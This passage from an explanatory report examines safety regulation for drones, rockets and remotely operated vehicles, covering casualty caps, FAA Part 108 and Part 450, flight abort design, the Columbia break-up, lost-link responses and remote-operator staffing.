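An average over the whole flight can hide a short period of high risk. Suppose the invented drone spends 59 minutes over desert with one person per square kilometre and one minute over a town with 6,000. Its average for the hour is about 0.1 casualties per million hours, but the rate during the minute over the town is six. The Range Commanders Council therefore also tells planners to avoid places such as towns, schools and stadiums, where the momentary risk would exceed the acceptable level.

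The standard offers two other ways to approve a test. If the range can keep the drone over unpopulated land, D is zero and nobody has to estimate the other terms. If it can't, and there are too few data for a calculation, the range commander can rely on a qualitative assessment, but only if the need for the test is compelling. Commanders can also accept a risk above the limit if they document the reasons.

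Whichever route the commander uses, the risk must be no greater than in a test of a piloted aircraft. That limit could be stricter or looser than one casualty per million hours, depending on the piloted aircraft.

### Sorting civilian flights by population

Civilian regulators deal with far more operators than a test range does, and many of those operators could not produce a reliable casualty estimate. Regulators can instead sort flights into classes and attach conditions to each class, as Europe's SORA procedure does with the ground-risk classes described earlier.

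Population density classes are easy to use but give operators uneven incentives to reduce risk. If a hypothetical class covered 500 to 5,000 people per square kilometre, an operator who moved a route from an area with 4,000 to one with 1,000 would cut the risk by three quarters and get no credit. Moving it from 510 to 490 would barely change the risk but might remove an expensive requirement.

The class also depends on the population data. In September 2025 EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, published *Guidelines on static population density data* for determining ground risk. Static data do not track people's movements, so a map may show a park as almost empty during a concert. A draft standard from ASTM, an American standards body, would give guidance on how to correct deficient maps, allow for shelter and count short passages over denser areas.

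The FAA's proposed Part 108 rule for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight sets five categories of population density, with restrictions that increase as the density rises, according to the agency's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) describes Category 1 as remote areas and Category 5 as the centres of major cities. The law firm Pillsbury says a permit would cover flights up to Category 3. Flights in Categories 4 and 5 would need a certificate, which requires a more thorough FAA review. The FAA would not allow flights over large open-air gatherings.

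Part 108 would allow drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg) to fly at up to 87 knots. At both limits, a drone would have about 600,000 joules of kinetic energy, 44 times as much as the one that fell at Henley. A direct hit would almost certainly kill a person, and many roofs would not stop the drone. Its operator would have to limit the risk mainly by choosing routes with few people below and keeping the crash rate low.

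The FAA proposed the rule in August 2025, and Congress has given the agency until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews federal rules for the White House, has had the rule since 10 July. The final rule will probably resemble the proposal. Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, told an industry event that what is already public is "very much what's coming", according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*.

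### More traffic under the same cap

Under a cap of one expected casualty per million flight hours, a delivery company that flies 10 million hours a year could cause about 10 casualties. If it doubled its traffic, the total could rise to 20, although every flight would be as safe as before.

The added risk can also be concentrated on a few people. Suppose the invented drone flies at 72 km/h along a route 100 metres wide. Each pass has about a one in 7 billion chance of hitting someone standing outdoors beneath the route. With 500 passes a day, a person who stood there all year would face a risk of about one in 40,000, which is 25 times what the FAA allows for one rocket launch. Few people spend that long outdoors, so the real figure would be lower, but someone who works outdoors next to a depot could face a large part of that yearly risk.

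The FAA's launch criteria have the same weakness, because they limit the risk from each launch but not the total risk over a year. In a hypothetical country where traffic seriously injures or kills 100 pedestrians per million people each year, one launch at the individual limit adds 1% to that risk for somebody who lives near the site, and weekly launches at the limit add 52%. Regulators who compare a new danger with a familiar one need to use the same period for both.

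A yearly limit for each area would solve this, but the regulator would then have to divide it among companies. If the first delivery company to arrive uses the whole allowance, later ones cannot fly, even if their drones are safer. To avoid this, the regulator could tighten the limit on each flight as traffic grows, which would push every company to improve. Part 108 would require operators to give the FAA an approximate number of daily flights for each area, which is some of the information the agency needs to track the total.

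### Failure rates and expert opinion

F is often the hardest quantity to estimate. A new drone may have flown 300 hours without a crash, but by the calculation used earlier for Autosub3's record, it could still crash as often as once in 100 hours. At that rate, the drone in the example would cause 100 casualties per million hours instead of one. To show with 95% confidence that it crashes no more than once in 10,000 hours, its operator would need to fly it for about 30,000 hours without a crash.

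Until then, the operator can compensate for the uncertainty by choosing a route over fewer people. Over land with ten people per square kilometre, even a drone that crashed once in 100 hours would cause only one casualty per million hours. The operator can build up flight hours there before asking to fly the drone over a suburb.

A drone's past flight hours are weaker evidence of its safety if its software keeps changing. The National Academies' *Evolving the Decision-Making Paradigm* (2018), a chapter of an expert committee's report on American drone regulation, notes that many manufacturers want to update their software frequently, as makers of consumer electronics do. An update may fix known bugs but can also introduce new vulnerabilities. The committee also found human error difficult to quantify because it depends on factors such as displays, training and rest.

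Because it had so little data, the FAA relied on experts to rate the probability and severity of each hazard. The committee criticised this process as subjective and hard to repeat, since two experts could rate the same risk differently. Ratings such as low, medium and high also can't be added or divided like numbers. There is no way to tell from them how many low risks add up to a medium one, or whether a parachute that moves a hazard from high to medium has halved the risk or cut it by 99%. The committee thought the 2017 version of SORA had the same basic problem, despite being more detailed.

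It called on the FAA to move to numerical estimates within five years, with applicants doing much of the analysis and the agency checking it. The estimates would still be uncertain. An applicant who guesses that F is 0.0001 has no better evidence than an expert who calls the risk low, and has a reason to guess low. But a reviewer can compare the guess with the drone's flight hours and recalculate the result with a worse figure, which is difficult to do with the word "low". The FAA already requires something similar of rocket launch companies, which must use statistically valid methods whose results are at least as cautious as the evidence from past accidents and tests, and must check their assumptions against the data after each flight.

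### When a cap keeps the more dangerous method in use

Forbidding a drone flight can increase the total risk to people. In the invented chimney example, the drone flight had expected casualties of 1 in 10,000, half those of the steeplejack's climb. The military range limit caps expected casualties for a half-hour flight at 1 in 2 million. A regulator who applied that limit would forbid the drone flight, and the steeplejack would climb the chimney instead, at twice the total risk.

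The National Academies committee thought the FAA was making this mistake. The agency considered the danger a drone operation added to the airspace but not the dangers it removed elsewhere. In 2005 it refused to let a Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, fly over the area that Hurricane Katrina had devastated, although the aircraft was fuelled and ready. By 2017 the agency had become more flexible and authorised drones to inspect the damage after Hurricane Harvey.

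The committee also used film-making as an example. Helicopter accidents killed 14 film and television workers in the United States between 1980 and 2014, or about 0.4 a year. If camera drones caused one casualty per million hours, they would have to fly 400,000 hours a year to cause that many casualties on the ground. This estimate leaves out collisions with other aircraft, but the margin is wide enough to support the committee's conclusion that drones would probably save lives overall.

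The committee recommended that the FAA allow any drone operation that reduces the total risk to society, even if it adds some risk to aviation. As a general rule this goes too far, because it would let an operator endanger bystanders whenever the risk to a worker fell by slightly more than the risk to bystanders rose. Film crews can usually protect bystanders by clearing the ground beneath the drone. The survey firm might likewise close the street for half an hour, which would keep drivers and pedestrians out of danger and still spare the steeplejack the climb.

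Where nobody can clear the ground of people, an exception to the cap is easier to justify if it covers only drone flights that replace more dangerous work, not extra flights a firm might add for convenience.

Trade associations for American electricity companies told the FAA that its proposed Part 108 was stricter than the waivers under which the companies already fly drones, and that current operations could not continue under it as drafted (APPA, EEI, LPPC and NRECA, *Comments on Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, 2025). The companies have an obvious interest in looser rules, but if a utility's only alternative is to send a helicopter or a climber, the FAA should count the danger of doing so before it tightens the conditions.

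### Changes at the FAA since 2018

When the committee wrote, operators of small drones needed a waiver to fly over people. The FAA proposed to relax this requirement in February 2019 and issued the final rule, *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People*, in January 2021. The rule permits four categories of flight. The first three depend on how badly the drone could injure someone on the ground, which is close to K in the equation, and the fourth is for drones with an airworthiness certificate. This is nearer to what the committee wanted than a general ban, though the timing alone does not show that the report led to the change.

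Progress on longer flights has been much slower. The committee wanted the FAA to update its rules within 18 to 36 months so that operators could follow published performance standards and would rarely need waivers. Part 108 would do much of this by letting manufacturers show that their drones meet standards agreed by the industry, but the FAA did not propose it until 2025. It also still uses density categories instead of casualty estimates. The ASTM draft may help with this, since it is meant to give operators agreed equations and values for a numerical assessment.

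The reporting duties in Part 108 could eventually do more than the categories to address the criticism. Operators would have to report each drone's flight hours, along with unplanned landings, losses of control or communication, and malfunctions that take a drone into an unauthorised area. If a hundred drones of one model each flew 1,000 hours in the first year, they would log 100,000 hours in total. If the model crashed once in 10,000 hours, the FAA would see about ten crashes, enough to estimate F roughly without relying on the manufacturer's opinion.

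## Stopping or destroying the machine to protect people

Drone operators can protect people by making crashes rare, but rockets still fail too often for this approach to work. According to *FAA Proposed Consequence Protection Criteria for Flight Safety Systems and Flight Abort* (Wilde, 2019), the most reliable expendable rockets, such as the Delta II, failed on about one launch in 100. New rockets from experienced manufacturers failed on nearly a third of their early launches, and those from inexperienced manufacturers failed about twice as often. By comparison, American airliners had about three accidents per ten million departures.

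Rocket operators therefore rely on flight abort to keep an errant rocket from flying towards a town. Destroying the rocket with explosive charges also disperses its propellant in the air. A rocket that hits the ground with full tanks usually explodes and endangers a much larger area than falling debris does. Wilde, who works for the FAA, reported that every American orbital launch had used some kind of flight safety system, and that no American launch had seriously injured or killed a member of the public. The safety systems may not be the only reason for that record, since many launch sites face the open sea.

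### From tracking to the destruct command

On a traditional launch, ground radar follows the rocket while the rocket radios down its position and the condition of its systems. The FAA's older rules required tracking sources that were independent of one another, with at least one independent of the rocket's guidance system. Otherwise, a guidance fault could send the rocket the wrong way and also make it appear on course.

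A computer on the ground uses the tracking data to calculate the instantaneous impact point, which is where the rocket would land if its engines stopped at that moment. This point moves much faster than the rocket. Suppose a rocket is 30 km up, climbing at 800 metres per second and moving downrange at 1,000 metres per second. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, it would land 194.7 km ahead. If its engines add 20 metres per second to its downrange speed over the next second while it climbs at the same rate, the impact point moves 5.6 km, to 200.3 km, while the rocket travels 1 km downrange.

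Before a rocket launch, safety engineers draw limit lines on a map around the places they need to protect. During the flight, a safety officer called the mission flight control officer watches the rocket's predicted impact point on that map. If the point crosses a line, the officer sends a destruct command to a receiver aboard the rocket, and explosive charges destroy it.

The lines have to be some distance from a coast or town because the impact point keeps moving until the engines stop, and debris spreads as it falls. In the example, a three-second delay would move the impact point about 17 km. If the wind could carry debris another 5 km, the line would have to be at least 22 km offshore.

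### Handing the decision to an onboard computer

In an automated flight safety system, a computer aboard the rocket checks the rocket's position and speed against limits stored on board and ends the flight itself if the rocket exceeds them. Wilde points out that the decision always follows rules written before the launch, whether a person or a computer makes it.

The clearest gain is speed. FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021) lists hardware, software, communications and the safety officer's decision as sources of delay. An onboard computer removes the officer's decision time and the need to radio a command to the rocket. If this cut the delay from three seconds to 0.2, the impact point would move only about 1 km before the engines stopped, and the line could be 6 km offshore instead of 22. A rocket that strayed briefly would have an extra 16 km to recover, and people on the coast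 would be no less safe. Unlike moving a threshold, shortening the delay can reduce both false stops and missed stops.

An onboard system also has fewer parts that can fail. Where a failure could do the most harm, American rules require a reliability of 0.999 for the equipment aboard the rocket and 0.999 for any equipment on the ground. If both have to work, the chance that a command succeeds is 0.999 × 0.999, or about 0.998, so the combined system could fail about twice as often as the onboard equipment alone. Computers also don't get tired, whereas launch operators have to set rest requirements for staff with safety-critical tasks.

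Replacing the safety officer with a computer removes a person who might notice something the engineers had not anticipated. An officer might see that a display has frozen, or that a camera shows the rocket flying normally while the tracking data are absurd. A computer can allow for such conflicts only if somebody programmed it to. A mistake in its stored limits can also affect every rocket that carries them. An independent officer can resist pressure to let a rocket fly on, but when a computer makes the decision, that protection depends on the independence of the people who write and check its rules.

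The FAA's rules address some of this by requiring a team independent of the developers to test safety-critical software. The case for letting a computer decide is strong for rockets, because the decision only requires comparing a few measurements with fixed limits, and a few seconds matter. The case is weaker for a machine that has to interpret a crowded street to determine whether stopping is safe.

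### Measuring harm without guessing the failure rate

The threshold for stopping derived earlier, V/(V + H), depends on H, the harm that an errant machine would do. The FAA measures this harm in conditional expected casualties, which take the failure as given. If P₁ is the chance that the failure causes exactly one casualty, P₂ the chance of exactly two, and so on, then

conditional expected casualties = 1 × P₁ + 2 × P₂ + 3 × P₃ + …

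For example, a failure with an 8% chance of injuring one person and a 2% chance of injuring five has 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.18 conditional expected casualties.

Calculating the expected casualties if a rocket fails doesn't require estimating how often it will fail, which Wilde describes as typically the largest source of uncertainty in estimates of public risk. Suppose a rocket's failure would cause 0.002 expected casualties. If the rocket fails on 1% of launches, each launch has 0.00002 expected casualties, well within the FAA's overall limit of 0.0001. If it fails on 30% of launches, each has 0.0006, six times the limit. The maker of a new rocket has little evidence for choosing between those failure rates, but the conditional figure is 0.002 either way.

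Analysts still have to estimate how the rocket would break up, where the pieces would land and how many people would be indoors. They also have to identify possible failures, because the rules cover only those that are "reasonably foreseeable".

The FAA applies this measure through Part 450, its rules for launches and re-entries. In March the FAA (2026) announced that all such licences would now come under Part 450, which replaced four older sets of rules. eCFR's *Subpart C—Safety Requirements* gives an operator three ways to protect people outside the areas it controls. The operator can show that no foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 conditional expected casualties (one casualty per 1,000 such failures), use flight abort, or convince the FAA that the vehicle is reliable enough.

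Without the exception for reliable vehicles, the threshold would require airliners to have a flight safety system. Wilde reports that the average fatal airliner accident in the United States between 1984 and 2013 killed 0.9 people on the ground, which is 900 times the threshold. Yet such accidents caused only about 2.6 deaths on the ground per ten million departures. Wilde gives the converted airliner that carries the Pegasus rocket to its launch point as an example of a vehicle that would probably qualify for the exception.

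The rules also require a more reliable flight safety system above a higher threshold, 0.01. Wilde justifies this threshold partly by comparison with rules for storing explosives, which allow no more than one dangerous fragment per 600 square feet in places open to the public. A person presents a target of about six square feet, so the chance of being hit is 6/600, or 0.01. He also notes that the average fatal crash of a light aircraft causes about 0.03 casualties on the ground.

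The comparison with light aircraft supports the threshold only as a measure of how severe a crash would be. A rocket whose crashes are no worse than an aircraft's could still be much more dangerous to live under if it crashes far more often, so a launch also has to meet the overall limit, which accounts for the failure rate.

### What the Columbia break-up could have done

The space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas in February 2003, killing its seven crew. Searchers recovered about 90,000 pieces of debris, averaging nearly half a kilogram each. Nobody on the ground was hurt, which some people called a miracle.

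A study for the accident investigation board found that the most likely outcome of the space shuttle Columbia's breakup was no casualties on the ground. As Wilde summarises the results, the chance of at least one casualty on the ground was about one in five, given where and when the shuttle broke up. The estimate depended on how much of the shuttle reached the ground. The chance was 13% counting only the recovered debris, which was 38% of the shuttle's weight, and would have been 30% if the entire shuttle had reached the ground.

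The figure was low mainly because the debris fell on an area with only about 33 people per square kilometre. The study also considered a scenario in which the shuttle returned one orbit later and broke up at the same altitude, dropping its debris on Houston. The chance of at least one casualty would then have been between 0.89 and 0.98, with one or two casualties the most likely result.

The two break-ups differ only in where the debris lands, so conditional expected casualties depend on the machine's location as well as the machine itself. An operator has to recalculate them along the whole route. The FAA's 2019 proposal would have required a figure for each second of a launch until the vehicle reached orbit.

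The debris recovered from the shuttle alone gave 0.14 conditional expected casualties, even though it fell over thinly populated country. That is 14 times the higher threshold in today's rules. A destruct command would not have helped, because the shuttle was already breaking up over land. Once a vehicle is coming down from orbit, the operator can protect people better by routing it over less populated areas than by destroying it.

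### How reliable the safety system must be

The FAA has changed its position on how reliable a flight safety system needs to be when a failure would do only moderate harm. Wilde describes the 2019 proposal, which set a reliability figure for these cases. The current rules set no figure, but they require that no credible fault in the system increase the risk to the public, and that the operator test the design beyond the conditions it expects in flight. Draft guidance in the FAA's *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025) would accept a lower figure than the 2019 proposal.

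| Conditional expected casualties without a safety system | 2019 proposal | Current rules | 2025 draft guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.001 | No system needed | No system needed | No system needed |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.975 | No figure | 0.900 |
| Above 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.999 | Not covered |

All the figures are at 95% confidence. To demonstrate them by testing alone, an operator would need 29 tests without a failure for 0.900, 119 for 0.975 and 2,995 for 0.999, by the calculation used earlier for Autosub3's record. A successful complete test destroys the system, so few operators could afford thousands of them. The FAA therefore also relies on the system's design and on tests of its components. Under the draft, it would treat an operator that follows the guidance as having met the 0.900 requirement, so the figure would partly indicate good engineering practice rather than a measured success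 rate.

The lower figure is still defensible for the range it covers. If a failure would cause 0.01 expected casualties and the safety system misses one failure in ten, the remaining risk is 0.001 expected casualties per failure. At that level, the rules don't require a safety system.

More launches would make little difference to this. The White House wants at least 1,000 launches and re-entries a year by 2030, compared with 178 launches last year, according to CNA's *US proposes space launch rule changes in potential boost for SpaceX*. If 1% of 1,000 flights failed and every failure required an abort, abort systems with a reliability of 0.900 would fail to stop about one flight a year. At an average of 0.01 casualties per missed abort, that would cause about one casualty a century. If the fleet were made up of new rockets that failed 30% of the time, missed aborts would cause about one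 casualty every three years.

### Limits that spare a healthy rocket

Part 450 lets a rocket that drifts from its planned path keep flying if it can still complete a "useful mission", meaning that it can deliver its satellite to a worthwhile orbit. Destroying every rocket as soon as it left its planned path would be simple, but it would waste many that could still do their job. The operator has to show that any path allowed under this rule would meet the overall limit on casualties if it had been planned from the start.

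Once the rocket can no longer achieve a useful mission, the operator has to end the flight before continuing it increases the risk to people in uncontrolled areas. This is consistent with the earlier formula, because V is zero when the rocket is worth nothing to its owner, so even a small risk to people justifies ending the flight.

A line that no rocket may cross would prevent some useful missions that pass over populated land, so engineers leave a gate in the line. Suppose a rocket's path crosses 300 km of ocean and then an inhabited island. Just before the impact point reaches the island, the safety system checks whether the rocket's speed, direction and other critical measurements are within the range expected for a healthy vehicle. If they are, the rocket may pass; otherwise, the system destroys it while the debris will still fall into the sea.

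The gate's position matters as much as the measurements it uses. A rocket that passes a check 200 km offshore may develop a fault before it reaches the island, but a check 2 km offshore may leave no time to act before debris starts falling on land. The check should come as late as possible while leaving room for the delay and the spread of debris.

Part 450 also lets an operator follow a simpler rule of keeping all dangerous debris out of uncontrolled areas, as long as the safety system meets the 0.999 standard. This avoids much of the analysis of useful missions and conditional casualties, but may give a healthy rocket less room to deviate.

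### Destroying a healthy rocket, or an errant one too late

The safety system can still destroy a healthy rocket if a ground receiver fails. Part 450 requires the system to abort the flight when its tracking data are invalid and further flight could break a limit.

Destroying the rocket at the first missing signal would cause many unnecessary aborts, so engineers work out how long it can safely fly without tracking. Suppose that when tracking was lost, the rocket's predicted impact point was 100 km from the nearest limit line and could move toward it at no more than 5 km per second. The officer can wait at most 20 seconds for the signal to return, minus the time needed to carry out the abort. If the impact point was 10 km away, the officer has less than two seconds.

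The rules also require an abort when the rocket is nearing a condition that could disable the safety system and further flight could break a limit. An operator may therefore lose a rocket that would have recovered. But if the operator waits for certainty, the rocket could turn towards a town when the operator can no longer stop it.

An abort can also come too late. Operators have to allow for the time between the rocket crossing a limit and the safety system activating, but the impact point can keep moving after the charges fire, until the rocket stops accelerating. If the charges open the tanks without stopping the engines, and the engines run for another ten seconds, the impact point in the earlier example could move another 56 km.

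The draft guidance tells operators to count a termination system's reliability as zero if the system cannot survive the conditions in which it may need to act. For example, an onboard computer that worked perfectly in the laboratory would be useless if the fault that sent the rocket off course also shook the computer apart.

The draft defines reliability as ending the flight when required and not ending it by mistake. The two goals can conflict. Suppose an engineer can fit several identical channels, each of which fails to act 1% of the times it should and fires by mistake on 0.1% of flights. The effect of adding channels depends on how many must fire to end the flight.

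| Arrangement | Missed stop when needed | False stop per flight |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 0.1% |
| Two channels, either can fire | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Two channels, both must agree | 2% | 0.0001% |
| Three channels, any two must agree | 0.03% | 0.0003% |

With two channels, the engineer can reduce one type of error only by increasing the other, but with three, both error rates fall well below those of a single channel. The figures assume that the channels fail independently. If all three use the same faulty map, they will all be wrong in the same way. The draft guidance describes redundancy and physical separation as common ways to keep one event from disabling the whole system, but separating the hardware will not correct a mistake in shared software.

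### When stopping would cause the harm

Destroying a rocket changes where its debris lands and sometimes increases the danger. Launches from Florida to the International Space Station typically pass over parts of Europe while the upper stage is still firing. By then the heavy lower stages have fallen into the ocean, and the impact point usually crosses populated land in a few seconds. Wilde notes that aborting the flight during such a crossing can't keep all debris out of populated areas and in some cases could increase the risk.

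Suppose an upper stage develops a fault while its impact point is over a populated country. Destroying it immediately would cause 0.01 expected casualties. If it keeps flying, there is a 90% chance that its impact point will move safely out to sea and a 10% chance that it will fail first, and a failure would cause 0.02 expected casualties. Letting it continue would therefore cause 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 expected casualties, a fifth as many as destroying it immediately. The safety officer should let it keep flying, even if the mission has already failed.

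Part 450 requires operators to set their limits to avoid aborts that would increase the total risk to the public compared with continued flight. The FAA's 2021 guidance states this principle in a heading, "Abort Should Never Increase Risk". Applying it requires estimating what will happen if the flight continues, and those estimates are uncertain when the vehicle is already behaving abnormally. Engineers can avoid some of these decisions by placing a gate before populated land.

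Designers can also make the vehicle break up without a command. SpaceX built a weak spot into the heat shield of its Dragon capsule so that a launch failure during overflight would destroy it. Otherwise, the capsule might have reached the ground intact with full propellant tanks and exploded. This protection needs no radio link or decision, but the designers must ensure that the weak spot doesn't fail during a normal return.

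Road vehicles have a similar problem. If a driverless car's standard response to a collision is to pull over and clear the road, it will drag anyone trapped underneath. Stopping immediately would be safer for that person, but a car that always did so could stop on a railway crossing, with its passengers in the path of a train. Neither response is always safe, so the car needs to detect where people are before it responds.

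### The changes proposed in November 2026

The FAA has proposed three changes to these rules and is taking comments until 9 December, according to Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026). One would let operators switch flight abort off for one phase of flight and back on for a later one. Currently, an operator can stop using flight abort against high-consequence failures only if it would bring no material benefit for the rest of the flight.

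Suppose a rocket crosses a long stretch of empty ocean, where destroying it protects nobody, before approaching a populated coast. Switching off the destruct system over the ocean would prevent a tracking fault there from destroying a healthy rocket. But the system must then be switched back on, and that step can fail. If it failed once in 1,000 flights, a system with a reliability of 0.999 would miss about twice as many necessary stops near the coast as it would if left on throughout. An operator should therefore confirm that the system is on again while there is still time to end the flight over water.

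Another proposal concerns the limit of 0.01 conditional expected casualties for rockets that leave their intended path. Some applicants thought they had to calculate separate figures for aborted flights and for flights that stray outside the limits of a useful mission, while others calculated only one. The FAA would require a single average covering both outcomes for each type of failure in each significant period of flight.

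An average can meet the limit even when one of the possible outcomes exceeds it. Suppose half of engine faults end in an abort that causes 0.002 expected casualties, and the other half end with the rocket straying and causing 0.016. The average is 0.009, which is within the limit that the stray flights exceed. The average also depends on the assumed even split, so it reintroduces some guesswork about probabilities, though only about what happens after a failure, not about how often the rocket fails.

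The remaining proposal covers vehicles that fall from orbit naturally, without operator control. Flight abort is no use for these, so the operator could instead show that the vehicle would break into pieces small enough to make multiple casualties from a single event unlikely. The FAA argues that the pieces would spread over very large areas, most of them probably thinly populated. The Columbia study partly supports this argument, since it found that two or more casualties were about a tenth as likely as at least one. But its Houston estimate shows how much the danger depends on where the pieces fall, which the operator can't choose in an uncontrolled descent.

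All three proposals would make the rules easier to meet. AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* reports that the agency plans a broader overhaul of its space licensing in 2027.

### Choosing a stop for other machines

The general design rule is to make the decision while stopping is still harmless. For the chimney drone, this means checking the battery before it crosses the busy road. If the charge is doubtful, the pilot can land it in the field and lose only the drone. Once it is over the traffic, ditching it would cause the accident the pilot wants to prevent. Even if the battery had a 20% chance of failing before the far side, flying on would be only a fifth as likely as ditching to drop the drone onto the road.

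The safest way to stop therefore changes during the task, so the operator has to choose one for each stage beforehand. The drone can land if it is over the field, but it should continue to the far side if it is over the road. If it is near a worker, it may be safest to hover until the worker has moved away, provided it has enough charge. An emergency button that always cuts the motors would be suitable over the field but dangerous over the road or near a worker.

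The stop also needs sensors and power that the original fault is unlikely to disable. If the drone's battery gauge is wrong, a landing system that relies on the same gauge may land the drone unnecessarily or let it keep flying with a failing battery. A separate voltage sensor would let the pilot catch the error, and it costs little compared with the drone or an accident on the road.

On some routes, the machine has nowhere to stop safely. A heavy delivery drone that flies only over a dense city will endanger somebody wherever it comes down. Before flying it there, the operator needs good evidence that it rarely fails, as an airline does for its planes.

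## Remote control and the loss of the link

Under remote control, every picture and every command crosses a communications link that can be slow or drop out. An operator may decide in time to land a failing drone, but the command may arrive late or never. The operator may also be too busy to respond, because companies often assign a few staff to many machines.

### From the camera to the brakes

Remote control is a loop. The machine's sensors record its surroundings and the link carries the picture to the operator. The operator decides what to do and sends a command, which the machine carries out. Meanwhile the machine keeps moving. The distance it covers before it begins to respond is

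distance = speed × (picture delay + reaction time + command delay).

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, gives communication delays for several companies that run driverless vehicles. At Motional, information took 300 milliseconds to travel from the car to the remote staff and 80 milliseconds to travel back. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a car that someone is driving over that link at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second). If the driver needs one second to see the pedestrian and brake, the car travels about 18.5 metres before its brakes come on, compared with 13.4 metres if the same driver were in the seat. The delay adds about five metres at 30 mph, but less than two at 10 mph.

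Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A varying delay is also harder to allow for than a steady one. May Mobility reported a typical one-way delay of 100–140 milliseconds but a worst case of 500. At 30 mph, a vehicle travels about five metres in that extra time.

Companies can reduce the danger by keeping remotely driven cars slow. Tesla lets its remote staff drive at up to 10 mph, which makes collisions milder but doesn't prevent them. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which relays an analysis by the news site Electrek, lists collisions with a metal fence at 8 mph, a construction barrier at 9 mph and a parked SUV at 0.4 mph. At 0.4 mph, a car covers only 25 cm during a 1.38-second delay, so a poor view of the gap may have mattered more. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its staff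 take over, so outsiders can't calculate a collision rate.

The other approach is to have remote staff advise the car instead of driving it. Delay is less of a problem with advice, because the car can stay stopped until the answer arrives and then check it against its sensor data. Every company told Markey's office that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. But federal accident investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Markey's office did not establish whether delay played any part.

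### What the machine does when the link fails

Lost link means that a remotely controlled machine no longer receives its operator's commands. *First, Do No Harm* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reproduces FAA figures for drones flown by American universities and public bodies between 2009 and 2014. The figures total 72 lost-link events in about 8,400 flight hours, or one every 117 hours. Today's drones may lose link less often, but operators need to plan for an event that common.

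The operator has to choose the machine's response beforehand, since nobody can correct it once the link has gone.

| Response | What it usually favours | When that changes |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the task | The mission | The route leads over people or a border, or the task becomes dangerous without a human to call it off |
| Hold position | The machine and the mission, if the link soon returns | The battery runs low, or the machine is blocking a road |
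| Return to base | The machine | The way home crosses people or other aircraft, or leads an enemy to the crew |
| Land or pull over | People further along the route | The nearest ground is a road or a crowd |
| End the flight | People further along the route, at the machine's expense | People are directly below |

As with stopping the chimney drone, the safest response to a lost link can change during a flight, so the operator may have to set a different response for each stage.

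In its advisory standard, the Range Commanders Council suggests that test planners check whether "fly home" software keeps a drone inside its assigned airspace. For flights outside airspace reserved for such tests, it also suggests checking that the software won't increase the risk to other aircraft or people on the ground, since a route that saves the drone can still endanger people.

Someone must also decide how long the machine waits before it responds to a lost link. In March 2012, a drone belonging to Middle Tennessee State University waited ten seconds, then flew its programmed route and landed itself undamaged. The crew could not find the cause in an hour of testing on the ground, and the link failed repeatedly on a later flight the same day. At 15 metres per second, a drone travels 150 metres in ten seconds. A shorter wait would reduce that distance but send the drone home for brief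 interruptions that would have cleared up by themselves.

To return to base after losing its link, an aircraft must also still be able to fly. In April 2009 a Predator carrying a Hellfire missile lost the link that sends data to the ground and never returned to its base in the Afghan war zone. Searchers found the wreckage the next day, the U.S. Air Force (2009) reported. Another Predator disappeared in May after losing the same kind of link, according to *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009), and searchers never found it. Together the two aircraft were worth about $8.5m. A failure aboard an aircraft that disables the link may also disable whatever the aircraft needs to get home.

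A crew may cut the link on purpose. U.S. Air Force investigators found that when a generator failed aboard a Reaper, its crew programmed a route towards another control station and switched off the satellite link to save the battery. The second crew regained control, but by then the battery was too weak for a safe landing, and supervisors had them ditch the aircraft in the mountains.

### The Reaper that kept flying

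On 13 September 2009 a crew lost control of a Reaper drone on a combat mission over Afghanistan. The drone stayed on a course that would have taken it out of the country, so a crewed aircraft brought it down in a remote area, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*. The Air Force had no reports of injured civilians.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* adds details from leaked Pentagon documents that The New York Times had described. The drone was armed and heading for Tajikistan, and repeated attempts to regain control had failed. An F-15E fighter fired a missile that knocked out the drone's engine. At the last minute, the drone's remote crew regained the link and steered it into a mountainside.

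If the link had returned a little earlier, the crew might have saved the aircraft. But the Air Force could not count on that, and every minute of waiting brought an armed drone closer to another country. Shooting it down over empty mountains put people at less risk than shooting it down later over a town. Harwood's *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan* reports that a few days afterwards the Air Force still did not know why the crew had lost control. The case therefore doesn't show whether a better lost-link routine would have helped.

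### One agent for forty cars

Remote help requires a person who is free to answer as well as a working link. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. This ratio works because each car needs help only occasionally, and usually at a different time from the others.

In a simplified example, one agent looks after 40 cars. Each car sends a request every two hours on average, and answering takes an average of one minute. The agent therefore receives 20 requests an hour and is busy a third of the time. If requests arrive independently and answering times vary randomly, the average wait is

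wait = answering time × (share of time busy/share of time free),

or 1 × (1/3)/(2/3), which is half a minute. The wait rises slowly at first and then very fast.

| Requests per hour | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 30 seconds |
| 40 | 67% | 2 minutes |
| 50 | 83% | 5 minutes |
| 57 | 95% | 19 minutes |
| 80 | 100% | No stable average: the queue grows by 20 an hour |

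Sharing agents shortens the wait considerably. If 70 agents jointly served 2,800 cars, the average wait at 50 requests per agent would be under a second, because an agent would nearly always be free. A company that judged its staffing by ordinary days could easily conclude that it had more agents than it needed.

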